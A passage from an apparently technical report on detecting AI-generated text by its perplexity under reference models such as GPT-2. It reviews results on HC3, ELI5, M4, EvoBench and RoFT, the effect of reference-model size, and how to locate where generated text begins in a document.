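Preference training might narrow a model's output because the raters like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They model the reward $r$ that an answer $y$ to a request $x$ receives as its real usefulness plus a bonus for being likely under a plain model:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

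Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the plain model's probability for the answer, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. The estimate of $\alpha$ used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. Both answers in a pair had the same rating for correctness but could differ in overall helpfulness. The estimate was 0.57 using probabilities from one plain model and 0.65 using another's, so raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful.

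Preference training commonly maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the plain model. The best solution under this rule is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, only the first factor matters. It has the same form as a temperature of $1/\gamma$, applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, $\gamma$ is 2 and the effective temperature is 0.5. For three equally useful answers, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would then become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, as in the earlier example. Even a mild preference among raters can therefore narrow the output a good deal if the penalty is weak.

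The derivation is sound, but the evidence that raters are biased toward predictable text is weaker. Of two equally correct answers, one may be clearer or better organised, and clear writing may be both more helpful and easier to predict. In a small blind test that Nik Khah and Bahreini rated themselves, the more predictable story won in six of eight pairs, but three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic. Raters who choose the more predictable text may just be choosing the better one. Their reason makes little difference to a detector, since their choices reward predictable text either way.

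*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* instead attributes the loss of diversity to the penalty, which makes the model overweight majority opinions. Neither account explains the loss of diversity at the first stage, where the model imitates examples and no one ranks its answers. Since that stage often has the larger effect, raters' taste can be only part of the cause.

### What keeps the mismatch small

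Low entropy would not make text predictable to GPT-2 if chat models behaved like chat model B, whose habits have low probability under GPT-2. Chat models generally don't, most likely because they and GPT-2 were all trained on large collections of web text. They learned much the same grammar, idioms and common facts, so a phrase that one model gives a high probability will often get one from another. This is an inference, as no study here measures how much shared data reduces the divergence between a chat model and GPT-2.

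One model can find another's text predictable even if the two were trained on different data. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found that sharing training data with the generator was "not critically important" to a detector's success. Presumably a model can learn the common patterns from any broad sample of English. An old model can also find a much newer model's text predictable. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), personal narratives written by people had a perplexity of 22.8 under GPT-2, which fell to 17.7 after GPT-5.4 rewrote them.

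Chat training also tends to build on habits that plain models already have. The penalty in preference training discourages answers that are very unlikely under the plain model. Yang, Li and Holtzman tested how much of a chat model's regularity is present before chat training. The plain Llama-3-70B generated the text, but whenever its top choice had a low probability, a small chat model supplied one word. Most of these substitutions came early in the text, and after a few chatbot-style words the plain model's branching factor dropped quickly, making its text more predictable. The experiment did not include GPT-2, but if such openings affect it similarly, it will also predict the rest of a chatbot's answer better.

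The reference model doesn't have the user's request in its input, which causes some mismatch however similar the two models are. If a student asks for an essay about a museum in Lisbon, the chat model gives "Lisbon" a very high probability, while GPT-2 gives it a low one. Once the name has appeared, GPT-2 can use it to predict later mentions, so this part of the mismatch should shrink as the essay goes on.

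## Measurements of chat-model text under older and smaller models

A large comparison published in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, found that ChatGPT's answers had lower perplexity under GPT-2 than human answers to the same questions. Later tests on early chat models gave the same result. The size of the gap varies widely with the kind of writing, and results on newer models do not show it growing.

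### ChatGPT and human answers in HC3

*How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus, or HC3. Its English part has 24,322 questions, with 58,546 human answers and 26,903 from ChatGPT. About 70% of the questions come from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The others cover finance, medicine, computer science and general knowledge. The team entered the questions on ChatGPT's website and started a new conversation for each one, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They added "Explain like I'm five" to the Reddit questions to match the instructions the human writers followed.

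The researchers used the small GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of whole answers and of single sentences. At both levels, ChatGPT's scores cluster at low values, while human scores are generally higher and have a long tail of very high values. Chinese answers, scored with a Chinese version of GPT-2, show the same pattern.

The long tail of high perplexities raises the human average but does little to protect human writers from false accusations. With a threshold of 20, a detector classifies a text as human whether its perplexity is 100 or 500. The false positive rate depends on the human texts in the low range, where the human and generated distributions overlap.

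ChatGPT's vocabulary was also narrower. In a sample with one human answer and one ChatGPT answer per question, people used 79,157 different words and ChatGPT used 66,622, although its answers were longer (198 words on average, compared with 143 for people). This fits the explanation that a chat model's word choices have lower entropy than those of many different people.

Stock phrases account for little of the difference. Guo and colleagues removed every sentence that contained a telltale expression, such as "AI assistant" in ChatGPT's answers or "Nope" in the human ones, and retrained a classifier that uses GLTR's counts of token ranks under GPT-2. Its F1 score on whole answers was 98.3% with and without those sentences.

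Single sentences were harder to classify. The classifier reached an F1 score of 88.2% on sentences when trained on other sentences, but only 71.6% when trained on whole answers, probably in part because that version relied on token counts, which are lower in shorter texts. A teacher who wants to judge sentences would therefore do better to set the threshold using sentences.

The human and ChatGPT answers in HC3 differ in style as well as authorship. Volunteers who read them noticed slang, jokes, abbreviations such as "TL;DR" and sudden changes of topic in the human answers, while ChatGPT's were formal and organised. Slang and digressions probably raise perplexity whoever writes them. A student essay is usually closer in style to ChatGPT's answers than a Reddit comment is, so the perplexity gap between human and ChatGPT text may well be smaller for essays.

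### The size of the gap

Baidya and colleagues measured the perplexity gap between human and ChatGPT answers on HC3 in 2026. They kept one human and one ChatGPT answer per question and matched each human answer with a generated one whose word count was within 20% of its own. Matching matters because ChatGPT's answers were longer, and later tokens in a long text have more text before them, which tends to lower perplexity. They also had Mistral-7B answer 15,000 questions from ELI5, a collection drawn from the same Reddit forum. They scored both sets with three sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-Neo, a similar open model. The table gives median perplexities.

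| Reference model | Parameters | HC3: human | HC3: ChatGPT | HC3: AUROC | ELI5: human | ELI5: Mistral-7B | ELI5: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 44.31 | 11.35 | 0.910 | 40.43 | 17.99 | 0.907 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 33.09 | 8.17 | 0.905 | 30.92 | 12.95 | 0.928 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 26.42 | 6.38 | 0.892 | 25.08 | 10.02 | 0.931 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 125 million | 46.52 | 11.20 | 0.917 | 42.02 | 18.99 | 0.897 |
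| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 26.82 | 6.38 | 0.900 | 25.45 | 10.48 | 0.926 |

Under the small GPT-2, the HC3 median perplexities of 44.31 for human answers and 11.35 for ChatGPT answers correspond to log-perplexities of 3.79 and 2.43. The gap is 1.36 nats per token, so the typical probability of a token is about 3.9 times as high in a ChatGPT answer as in a human one. By the earlier estimate, the log-perplexity of a twenty-token sentence has a standard error of about 0.45, a third of this gap. For a five-token sentence, it is two-thirds of the gap.

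On ELI5 the gap is much smaller, at 0.81 nats, yet the AUROC is almost the same. AUROC depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of scores within each group. If the log-perplexities of both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\Delta$ is the distance between their centres, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. To produce the two AUROCs, $\sigma$ would have to be about 0.72 on HC3 and 0.43 on ELI5. A wider spread on HC3 is plausible, since it mixes several subjects and sources.

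The bell curves are an approximation, and they fit HC3 less well. The best threshold for the small GPT-2 classified 88.1% of the HC3 texts correctly, against 83.8% on ELI5. With equal numbers of human and generated texts, a detector that output only this yes-or-no classification would have an AUROC equal to its accuracy. Ranking the texts by their exact perplexity raises the AUROC by only 0.03 on HC3, compared with 0.07 on ELI5. Many of the misclassified HC3 texts must therefore lie far on the wrong side of the threshold.

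Three years before Baidya and colleagues, Guo and colleagues reported that generated text has low perplexity, using the same corpus and the same small GPT-2. Mitrović and colleagues' 2023 detector also relied on this finding. Baidya and colleagues call it a "critical polarity inversion", but it inverts only the rule that their own detector started with.

The gap between human and generated text is largest at the least probable tokens. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared human news articles with continuations by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, as the reference model. Among the least probable 15% of tokens in each text, the probability of the generated tokens was 9.7 times that of the human ones, while in high-probability positions it was only 1.4 times as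 high. People and machines both write many routine phrases, and they differ mainly in how surprising their less predictable words are. A short sentence may contain only one such word, or none.

### Differences between writing tasks

Other collections give much smaller gaps than HC3. One is M4, which covers several generators and subjects. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports average GPT-2 perplexities of 40.0 for human texts and 30.2 for generated texts in 200 samples from M4. The next table compares this result with the others in this report that used some version of GPT-2.

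| Human texts | Generated texts | Human perplexity | Generated perplexity | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 answers | ChatGPT's answers | 44.3 | 11.4 | 1.36 |
| Restaurant reviews | ChatGPT's own reviews | 84 | 34 | 0.90 |
| ELI5 answers | Mistral-7B's answers | 40.4 | 18.0 | 0.81 |
| Restaurant reviews | ChatGPT's rephrased reviews | 84 | 47 | 0.58 |
| M4 samples | Several generators | 40.0 | 30.2 | 0.28 |
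| Personal narratives | GPT-5.4's rewritten versions | 22.8 | 17.7 | 0.25 |

The figures for HC3 and ELI5 are medians and those for the reviews and M4 are averages, so small differences between rows mean little, but the largest gap is more than five times the smallest. Rewriting a person's text produced a smaller gap than writing from scratch, presumably because the rewritten version keeps many of the person's details and word choices.

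The M4 scores overlap heavily, with standard deviations of 19.3 for human texts and 12.2 for generated ones. If both sets of perplexities followed bell curves, a random generated text would have a lower perplexity than a random human one only about 67% of the time. The same samples also show that text can be more predictable without being more repetitive. GPT-2 predicted the generated texts better, but they were harder to compress with gzip, a program that shortens files by replacing repeated strings of characters.

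Whether a generator's text has human-like perplexity can depend on the task. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compares a Llama model with LLaDA, a diffusion model, which fills in words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Both models always took their most likely choice. When they rephrased human texts that had a perplexity of 43.0, Llama's versions scored 18.4 and LLaDA's scored 44.6. When they wrote abstracts of scientific papers, Llama's scored 25.3 and LLaDA's scored 17.3. A test on only one of these tasks would have suggested that diffusion models either escape perplexity detectors or are especially easy to catch, depending on which task was chosen.

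Generators can also differ widely within one kind of writing. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) reports results for plain likelihood on single sentences from essays. Plain likelihood is the average log-probability of a text's tokens. This is log-perplexity with the sign reversed, so it ranks texts exactly as perplexity does. The last column shows the share of generated sentences that plain likelihood detected at a 1% false positive rate.

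| Generator | AUROC | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM | 0.896 | 26.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.830 | 14.1% |
| GPT4All | 0.818 | 9.2% |
| ChatGPT-turbo | 0.759 | 5.5% |
| Dolly | 0.754 | 6.9% |
| Claude | 0.626 | 2.8% |

These shares are very low for a teacher who tolerates one false accusation per hundred human sentences. Even for ChatGLM, the most predictable of the six models, three in four generated sentences would pass as human. Two versions of ChatGPT also differ noticeably in the table, so a single figure for "ChatGPT" is hard to interpret.

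Comparing results between papers is harder still, because papers differ in how they split text into tokens, clean it and divide it into training and test sets. Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026) point this out in *DetectZoo*, a toolkit that runs many detectors under the same conditions. A fair comparison between generators must use the same prompts, human texts and reference model.

### Are newer generators more predictable?

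*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark designed for this kind of comparison, covering 29 versions of models from seven families. Each version received the same prompts for five kinds of text, with 150 human examples of each kind. The models continued news stories, fiction and peer reviews in about 150 words, answered medical questions in about 50 words, and reworded social media posts.

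*When AI Settles Down* (Sun, Bao and colleagues, 2026) scored the EvoBench texts by plain likelihood under Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model far newer than GPT-2.

| Generator family | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.888 |
| Claude | 0.797 |
| Gemini | 0.789 |
| GPT-4o | 0.778 |
| GPT-4 | 0.778 |
| Qwen | 0.774 |
| Llama 2 | 0.617 |

Llama 3's text measured as much more predictable than Llama 2's, but the reference model belongs to the Llama 3 family, which probably makes its relatives' text easier to predict. The Llama 2 group is also unusual because half of its members are pruned models, which developers have made smaller by removing parts of the network. Yu and colleagues tested the two halves separately, with the plain Llama-2-7B as the reference model. The AUROC was 0.86 for the models with chat training or other additional training and 0.39 for the pruned ones,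 whose text was less predictable than the human examples. The average of the two is close to Sun and colleagues' 0.617, so that figure does not represent a typical Llama 2 chatbot.

The scores of about 0.78 for GPT-4 and GPT-4o also can't be compared with the 0.91 for ChatGPT on HC3 to show a change over time, because the tasks and human texts are different, and the EvoBench texts include very short answers and reworded posts. Task has a large effect within EvoBench too. For the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, a curvature detector called Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.97 on fiction but 0.58 on reworded posts. Its average over all five tasks varied much less between the versions of GPT-4o, from 0.73 to 0.80.

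Yu and colleagues held prompts and human texts fixed and found that text from more capable OpenAI models was less predictable under GPT-J and GPT-Neo. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.770 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.724 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.696 for GPT-4-turbo. They then had each model write its texts again, and no score moved by more than 0.012, so random variation in sampling does not explain the order. The three versions date from the same six months of 2024, and the most recent, GPT-4o-mini, scored between the other two. The difference therefore seems to reflect the models' capability or training and not simply their age.

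Successive versions within a family show no rise in predictability either. Yu and colleagues summarise the change with a score close to the average difference, in AUROC points, between a family's base version and its other versions. For plain likelihood, the score was practically zero for GPT-4, −0.9 for GPT-4o, −3.8 for Claude Sonnet and −8.3 for a group of Claude Haiku and Claude Opus. Only Llama 3 had a gain, of 0.4. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024.

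Evidence on later models is thinner and mostly indirect. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, write plain prose without headings from the same 1,000 prompts at a temperature of 1. The same models then classified each text as written by a person or a machine. Their average accuracy was 80.0% on sets with text from Llama 3.3 and 72.8% on sets with text from Claude Opus 4.7. Text from the newest models was generally harder to recognise, but the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 99.2% across all the sets.

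Those judgements could rest on structure, content or tone, so they do not measure how predictable the texts are. They do show that recent generated text still differs from human writing in ways a strong model can recognise. Because the texts and prompts are public, researchers could directly compare the perplexity of text from older and newer generators by scoring it with GPT-2.

Sun and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, by measuring the local spread of surprisal instead of its average. They computed the standard deviation of surprisal in windows of 20 tokens over the second half of each text. It averaged about 30% lower in ten ordinary chat models than in human writing, and 18% lower in three reasoning models (25% for o3-mini, 18% for QwQ-Plus and 11% for DeepSeek-R1). For DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same company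 as R1, it was 32% lower.

Surprisal cannot fall below zero, so very predictable text tends to have a small spread. The results are therefore weak evidence that reasoning models write less predictably than other chat models, but average surprisal might not follow the same pattern as the spread. The only GPT-2 perplexities here for a model from 2026 are for GPT-5.4's rewritten narratives. Their gap of 0.25 nats is less than half the gap for ChatGPT's rephrased reviews, but personal narratives and restaurant reviews are too different for this comparison to show much about the two generators.

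The available measurements therefore do not support the idea that chat-model text becomes easier to predict with each generation. If a teacher sets a threshold using answers from early ChatGPT, it will probably miss more text from some later models.

### Does a smaller reference model work better?

Mireshghallah and colleagues found that smaller language models were better than larger ones at detecting generated text. They used 23 reference models, with between 70 million and 6.7 billion parameters, to score text from 15 generators. Each test used 300 human texts and 300 generated ones, which the generators wrote by continuing the first 20 tokens of the human texts.

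The contrast was clearest within OPT, a family of open models from Facebook. The 125-million-parameter version detected ChatGPT's text with an AUROC of 0.81, while the 6.7-billion-parameter version scored 0.58. On GPT-3's text, the figures were 0.81 and 0.67. Partly trained models also did better than their final versions. In the Pythia family, which has public copies from different stages of training, the final copy was consistently the worst detector.

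These tests scored texts by curvature, which compares a text's probability with that of slightly altered copies, so the AUROCs do not apply directly to perplexity. But Mireshghallah and colleagues also plotted ordinary log-likelihoods under three sizes of OPT and found a similar pattern. Generated text was consistently more probable than human text under the smallest model, but usually about as probable or less so under the largest.

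The researchers suggest that a language model gives high probability to text from models of its own size or larger, and lower probability to text from smaller ones. A small reference model therefore gives high probability to text from a wide range of generators. A large one also predicts human writing better, which narrows the gap between human and generated text. They suggest that partly trained models do well for a related reason, because they have not yet fitted their training data closely.

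The earlier example with "The city is" shows how a better reference model can be a worse detector. The human writers there had an expected surprisal of 1.12 nats and chat model A had 0.82, a gap of about 0.31 before rounding. Suppose a better reference model learned the human probabilities exactly: 0.4 for "big" and 0.3 each for "large" and "vast". The human writers' surprisal would fall to 1.09, their entropy, while chat model A's would rise to 0.97. The gap would shrink to 0.12, because the new model gives less probability to "big", the chat model's favourite. In general, a perfect model of human writing ($P = Q_h$) leaves a gap of

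$$H(Q_h) - H(Q_g) - \mathrm{KL}(Q_g\,\|\,Q_h)$$

where $Q_h$ is the human source and $Q_g$ the generator. The gap is negative if the generator's departures from human usage outweigh its lower entropy, and generated text then looks less predictable than human text.

Something similar may happen with older generators. On MAGE, another benchmark, Sun and colleagues found that plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.31 on text from OPT models and 0.21 on text from models by EleutherAI, the group behind GPT-J and GPT-Neo. Values this far below 0.5 mean that human text was more predictable than the generated text under Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For OpenAI's models, the AUROC was 0.89. Sun and colleagues attribute such differences to mismatches between the generators and the reference model. The sampling settings may also have contributed.

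Yu and colleagues cite DetectGPT, the 2023 paper that introduced curvature as a test for generated text, in support of the view that detection depends heavily on a close match between the reference model and the generator. For text from a very large chat model, that would seem to favour a large reference model. This view conflicts less than it appears to with the case for small models. In Mireshghallah and colleagues' own tests, the small OPT's AUROC was on average 0.07 lower than each generator's AUROC on its own text. The generator is still usually the best reference model when it is known and available, but a small model is a good substitute otherwise.

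Related training data also helped a little. On text from the largest OPT model, that model itself had an AUROC of 0.91, and the smaller OPT models had between 0.87 and 0.89. The smallest GPT-Neo, trained on the same collection of text as OPT, had 0.86, and a GPT-2 of similar size, trained on different web pages, had 0.84.

In Baidya and colleagues' results, the size of the reference model had almost no effect on how well perplexity separated ChatGPT text from human text. Moving from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest lowered the AUROC from 0.910 to 0.892 on HC3 and raised it from 0.907 to 0.931 on ELI5. Moving from the smaller GPT-Neo to the larger also lowered it on HC3 and raised it on ELI5. Larger models predicted both ChatGPT and human text better, so the ratio between the two perplexities hardly changed. ChatGPT's median perplexity was between 24% and 26% of the human median under all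 five models.

Several differences could explain why size mattered so much in one study and so little in the other. Baidya and colleagues measured perplexity with reference models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, while Mireshghallah and colleagues measured curvature with models of up to 6.7 billion. Baidya and colleagues' text came from two chat models answering questions, whereas most of the generators in the other study were plain models continuing a text. Chat training lowers entropy so much that even a fairly strong reference model may predict the text easily. No study here varies these factors one at a time, so the cause is unknown.

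In EvoBench, the best reference model depended on which models generated the text. When Yu and colleagues replaced Llama-2-7B with a pruned version with 1.3 billion parameters, the AUROC of plain likelihood rose from 0.39 to 0.79 on text from the pruned generators and fell slightly, from 0.86 to 0.85, on text from the other Llama 2 models. The improvement fits the idea that small models are useful for detecting text from other small models, but the new reference model was also one of the generators in the test, so some of the text it scored was its own.

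*Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) presents a detector that measures how perplexity changes when the words of a text are shuffled. Its false positive rate was about 6 percentage points higher with GPT-2 as the reference model than with the newer GPT-Neo. With GPT-2, it also did worse on texts altered to avoid detection, and particularly on texts in languages other than English. GPT-2 Small is still a reasonable first choice for unaltered English prose, since larger versions offer no consistent advantage and need more computing power.

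A perplexity threshold does not carry over even between two sizes of GPT-2. Under GPT-2 Small, a threshold of 22.4 lies midway between the HC3 medians for human and ChatGPT answers on a logarithmic scale. Under GPT-2 XL, the median human answer scores 26.4, a little above that threshold. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a teacher who used the old threshold with the larger model would flag about 40% of the human answers.

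## The fall in perplexity where generated text begins

If a student writes the opening of an essay and a chat model writes the rest, log-perplexity under a single reference model should fall where the generated text begins. On average, the fall should roughly equal the gap between human and generated text. Kushnareva and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) tested whether a classifier can use this fall to find the first generated sentence.

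The fall is much harder to see in one document than in an average over many. Suppose it is 0.81 nats, the gap between human and Mistral-7B answers on ELI5. By the earlier estimate, the log-perplexity of a twenty-token sentence has a standard error of about 0.45, so the difference between two such sentences has a standard error of 0.63. Log-perplexity would then drop at the boundary about nine times in ten. But one in ten pairs of neighbouring human sentences would show a drop of at least 0.81 nats by chance. A ten-sentence text has nine such pairs, so more than half of all ten-sentence human texts would contain at least one drop that large.

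### RoFT and RoFT-chatgpt

The texts come from Real or Fake Text (RoFT), an online guessing game that Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RoFT* to study how well people recognise generated text. Players choose a genre and read a passage one sentence at a time. The first sentence is always written by a person. After each later sentence, the player decides whether a person or a machine wrote it, and the round ends when the player answers "machine". Choosing the first generated sentence earns five points. A late guess earns one point less for each sentence after that, and an early guess earns nothing.

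The passages cover four genres: *New York Times* articles, speeches by US presidents, recipes, and amateur short stories from Reddit. For *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues picked one of the first ten sentences of each document at random and replaced everything after it with a language model's continuation. If they picked the tenth sentence, which happened about 10% of the time, the passage stayed entirely human-written. Most of the continuations came from versions of GPT-2 and from CTRL, a model of similar size that can take a label such as "Politics" to steer its style.

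After removing duplicates, Kushnareva and colleagues had 8,943 RoFT texts. They then made a second collection, RoFT-chatgpt, by giving the same human openings to gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. They deleted failed outputs and any text containing "As an AI language model", which left 6,940 texts. Because the human openings are the same, results on the two collections differ mainly because of the continuations.

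The boundary in these texts is probably easier to find than one in a real essay. The reference model, GPT-2, is given the same human opening that the generator continued, so it has nearly all the context the generator had. A student who uses a chatbot may also give it instructions, a reading list or lecture notes. GPT-2 would not have these, so it would predict the generated part less well.

### The rule that the classifier learned

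In the revised study, the classifier receives the mean and standard deviation of the token log-probabilities in each sentence, which makes twenty numbers per text. The researchers tried two standard kinds of classifier, logistic regression and boosted trees. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each possible boundary and chooses the boundary with the highest sum. Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The reference model stays unchanged in both cases.

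In the logistic regression for a boundary after sentence $k$, Kushnareva and colleagues found the highest weights on the mean and standard deviation of sentence $k$, the last human one. The lowest weights were often on those of sentence $k+2$, the second generated one. A boundary therefore scores highly when the sentence before it is surprising and uneven and the text soon after it is predictable and regular. The researchers conclude that the classifier relies on a sudden fall in both numbers.

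The first generated sentence affects the choice of boundary even though it does not have the lowest weight. It has the highest weight in the sum for a boundary one place later, so if it is predictable, that competing sum goes down. To illustrate this with a simplified rule, let the score for a boundary after sentence $k$ be the log-perplexity of sentence $k$ minus that of sentence $k+2$. The text below, with invented values, has four human sentences and six generated ones.

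| Sentence | Log-perplexity | Score for a boundary after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | **1.3** |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 2.2 | – |
| 10 | 2.1 | – |

The rule correctly places the boundary after sentence 4, but sentence 3 scores nearly as high. If sentence 4, the last human sentence, had been a little more ordinary, with a log-perplexity of 3.1, its score would have been 0.9 and the rule would have placed the boundary one sentence too early. In the real results too, most of the classifier's wrong answers are close to the right one. Sentence 1 also scores fairly high, although there is no boundary there, because opening sentences tend to have high perplexity in any text.

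The first version of the study, *Artificial Text Boundary Detection with Topological Data Analysis and Sliding Window Techniques* (2023), used only the sentence means from GPT-2, and the weights showed the same pattern. The researchers also plotted sentence perplexity by position for each possible boundary. They saw "no evident spike" where the generated text began, and took this as a sign that finding a boundary may be far harder than classifying whole texts. The fall is therefore a statistical tendency that a classifier can use, but a teacher looking at a graph of one essay may well not see it.

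The first version says that gpt-3.5-turbo's text is more "natural" to GPT-2 than human text because the two models are similar. The revised version gives a related explanation for Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained partly on GPT-3.5's output. Both explanations concern the mismatch between the reference model and the generator, but the generator's lower entropy can also make perplexity fall. The coefficient pattern shows that perplexity tends to fall, but identifying which of the two causes is responsible would require the generator's own probabilities.

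### How often it finds the exact sentence

The table shows the share of texts in which each method correctly identified the first generated sentence or found that there was none. The perplexity and sentence-length results are for boosted trees.

| Method | RoFT | RoFT-chatgpt |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 15.3% | 13.8% |
| Sentence lengths only | 14.6% | 25.7% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 24.3% | 34.9% |
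| Phi-1.5 perplexity | 29.7% | 50.8% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 50% | 54.6% |
| Human players | 22.6% | – |

With GPT-2 as the reference model, the classifier did clearly better than guessing but was wrong on about two in three ChatGPT texts. With Phi-1.5, it came close to the best result for RoBERTa, a language model that reads a whole passage at once and does not generate text. Kushnareva and colleagues had adjusted all of RoBERTa's parameters on the labelled texts, and RoBERTa could use the actual words, while the perplexity classifier had only its twenty numbers.

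A teacher may only need to know roughly where the generated text begins. Logistic regression with Phi-1.5 found the exact boundary in 47% of the ChatGPT texts and came within one sentence in 73%, compared with 79% for RoBERTa. The researchers also trained boosted trees to predict the boundary's position as a number, with larger errors counting more heavily. These trees were exactly right only 32% of the time, but their root-mean-square error was 1.8 sentences instead of 2.2. They make fewer large mistakes partly because they avoid predicting positions near the start or end of the text. In the first version of the study, their predictions on the original RoFT clustered around the middle.

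Comparing the human result with the classifiers' is unfair because the game is harder than the classifiers' task. Players had to judge each sentence before seeing the next, while the classifiers saw all ten. The scoring also gave players a reason to wait, since an early guess earned nothing and a guess one sentence late still earned four points. In Dugan and colleagues' slightly different selection of rounds, players were exactly right 23.4% of the time. In rounds that contained generated text, 72.3% of their choices fell on a generated sentence, so they often noticed the change without finding where it began. The players were students on an advanced AI course. Nobody has reported how well players do on RoFT-chatgpt.

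Kushnareva and colleagues also asked two chat models to find the boundary without any training examples. On RoFT-chatgpt, gpt-3.5-turbo was right 7.1% of the time and GPT-4 9.1%, both worse than always answering that the text is human. Those results are now out of date as a measure of chat models' ability. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) finds that the strongest current models can tell from a single text whether a human or an AI wrote it. It tests judgments about whole texts, so it doesn't show how precisely those models would place a boundary.

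### Is ChatGPT's text more natural to these models?

The perplexity classifiers did better on ChatGPT's continuations than on those of the older models. Kushnareva and colleagues had expected RoFT-chatgpt to be the harder collection. They suggest that the newer model's text has low perplexity under GPT-2 because GPT-2 and gpt-3.5-turbo belong to the same family.

The sentence-length results weaken this argument. A classifier given only the length of each sentence improved by 11.1 points, from 14.6% to 25.7%, compared with a gain of 10.6 points for GPT-2's perplexity. ChatGPT's sentences evidently differ in length from human ones, which makes the boundary easier to find without any language model. Kushnareva and colleagues suggest the same explanation.

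Sentence length can also affect perplexity features. The standard deviation of token surprisals tends to come out too low when a sentence has only a few tokens. For a five-token sentence, it is on average at least a tenth below its true value if the surprisals are independent. A classifier trained on means and standard deviations could therefore learn something about length indirectly.

The improvement may also come from RoFT-chatgpt having only one generator, since the original RoFT mixes several models and sampling settings. Dugan and colleagues usually sampled from the largest GPT-2 with a top-p of 0.4, which should make text very predictable, but they also penalized repeated tokens, which makes it less predictable. For some texts they always took the most likely token, and for others they sampled from the full vocabulary. Dubois and colleagues found that a model's text can be much less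 predictable than human text when nothing limits the sampling. Perplexity in RoFT may therefore fall at some boundaries and rise at others, so a rule that looks only for falls would not fit both.

Some of the evidence favours predictability. A classifier based on the geometry of RoBERTa's internal representations dropped from 23.5% to 17.3% on RoFT-chatgpt, so that dataset is not easier for every method. Phi-1.5's gain of 21.1 points is also almost twice that of the length classifier. The best evidence that perplexity carries information that sentence length doesn't comes from the tests on new genres, where perplexity often remained useful even though sentence length became nearly useless.

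### Why Phi-1.5 does better than larger models

Phi-1.5 has 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the GPT-2 version in the comparison, yet it was 15.9 points more accurate on RoFT-chatgpt. With logistic regression, it found 47% of the exact boundaries, while LLaMA-2-7B, which has five times as many parameters, found 29.7%. Size therefore doesn't explain the difference, which Kushnareva and colleagues attribute to training data.

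*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reports that Phi-1.5 was trained on about 30 billion tokens, almost all of them textbook-style text generated by other language models. The only part that no model wrote is 6 billion tokens of computer code. The prompts used to generate the text included samples of web text, but the training data did not. Phi-1.5 therefore learned English prose almost entirely from machine-generated text, whereas GPT-2 learned it from web pages.

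This should widen the fall at the boundary from both sides. In the earlier example with "The city is", suppose a reference model trained mostly on chat-model text gives "big", "large" and "vast" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first two rows of the table repeat the earlier results for comparison.

| Reference model | Human surprisal | Chat model A's surprisal | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches human writers exactly | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
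| The original one | 1.12 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Trained on chat-model text | 1.32 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The last model predicts chat model A's text better than the original reference model does, and it predicts human text worse. Both changes help detection. A strong model trained on human text, such as LLaMA-2-7B, is probably closer to the first row, where the fall is smallest.

The size of Phi-1.5's lead fits this account. It was only 5.4 points ahead of GPT-2 on the original RoFT, where most of the generated text came from GPT-2 and related models. A poor match between Phi-1.5 and human web text could explain why it still led there, since this would raise the perplexity of the human part whichever model generated the rest.

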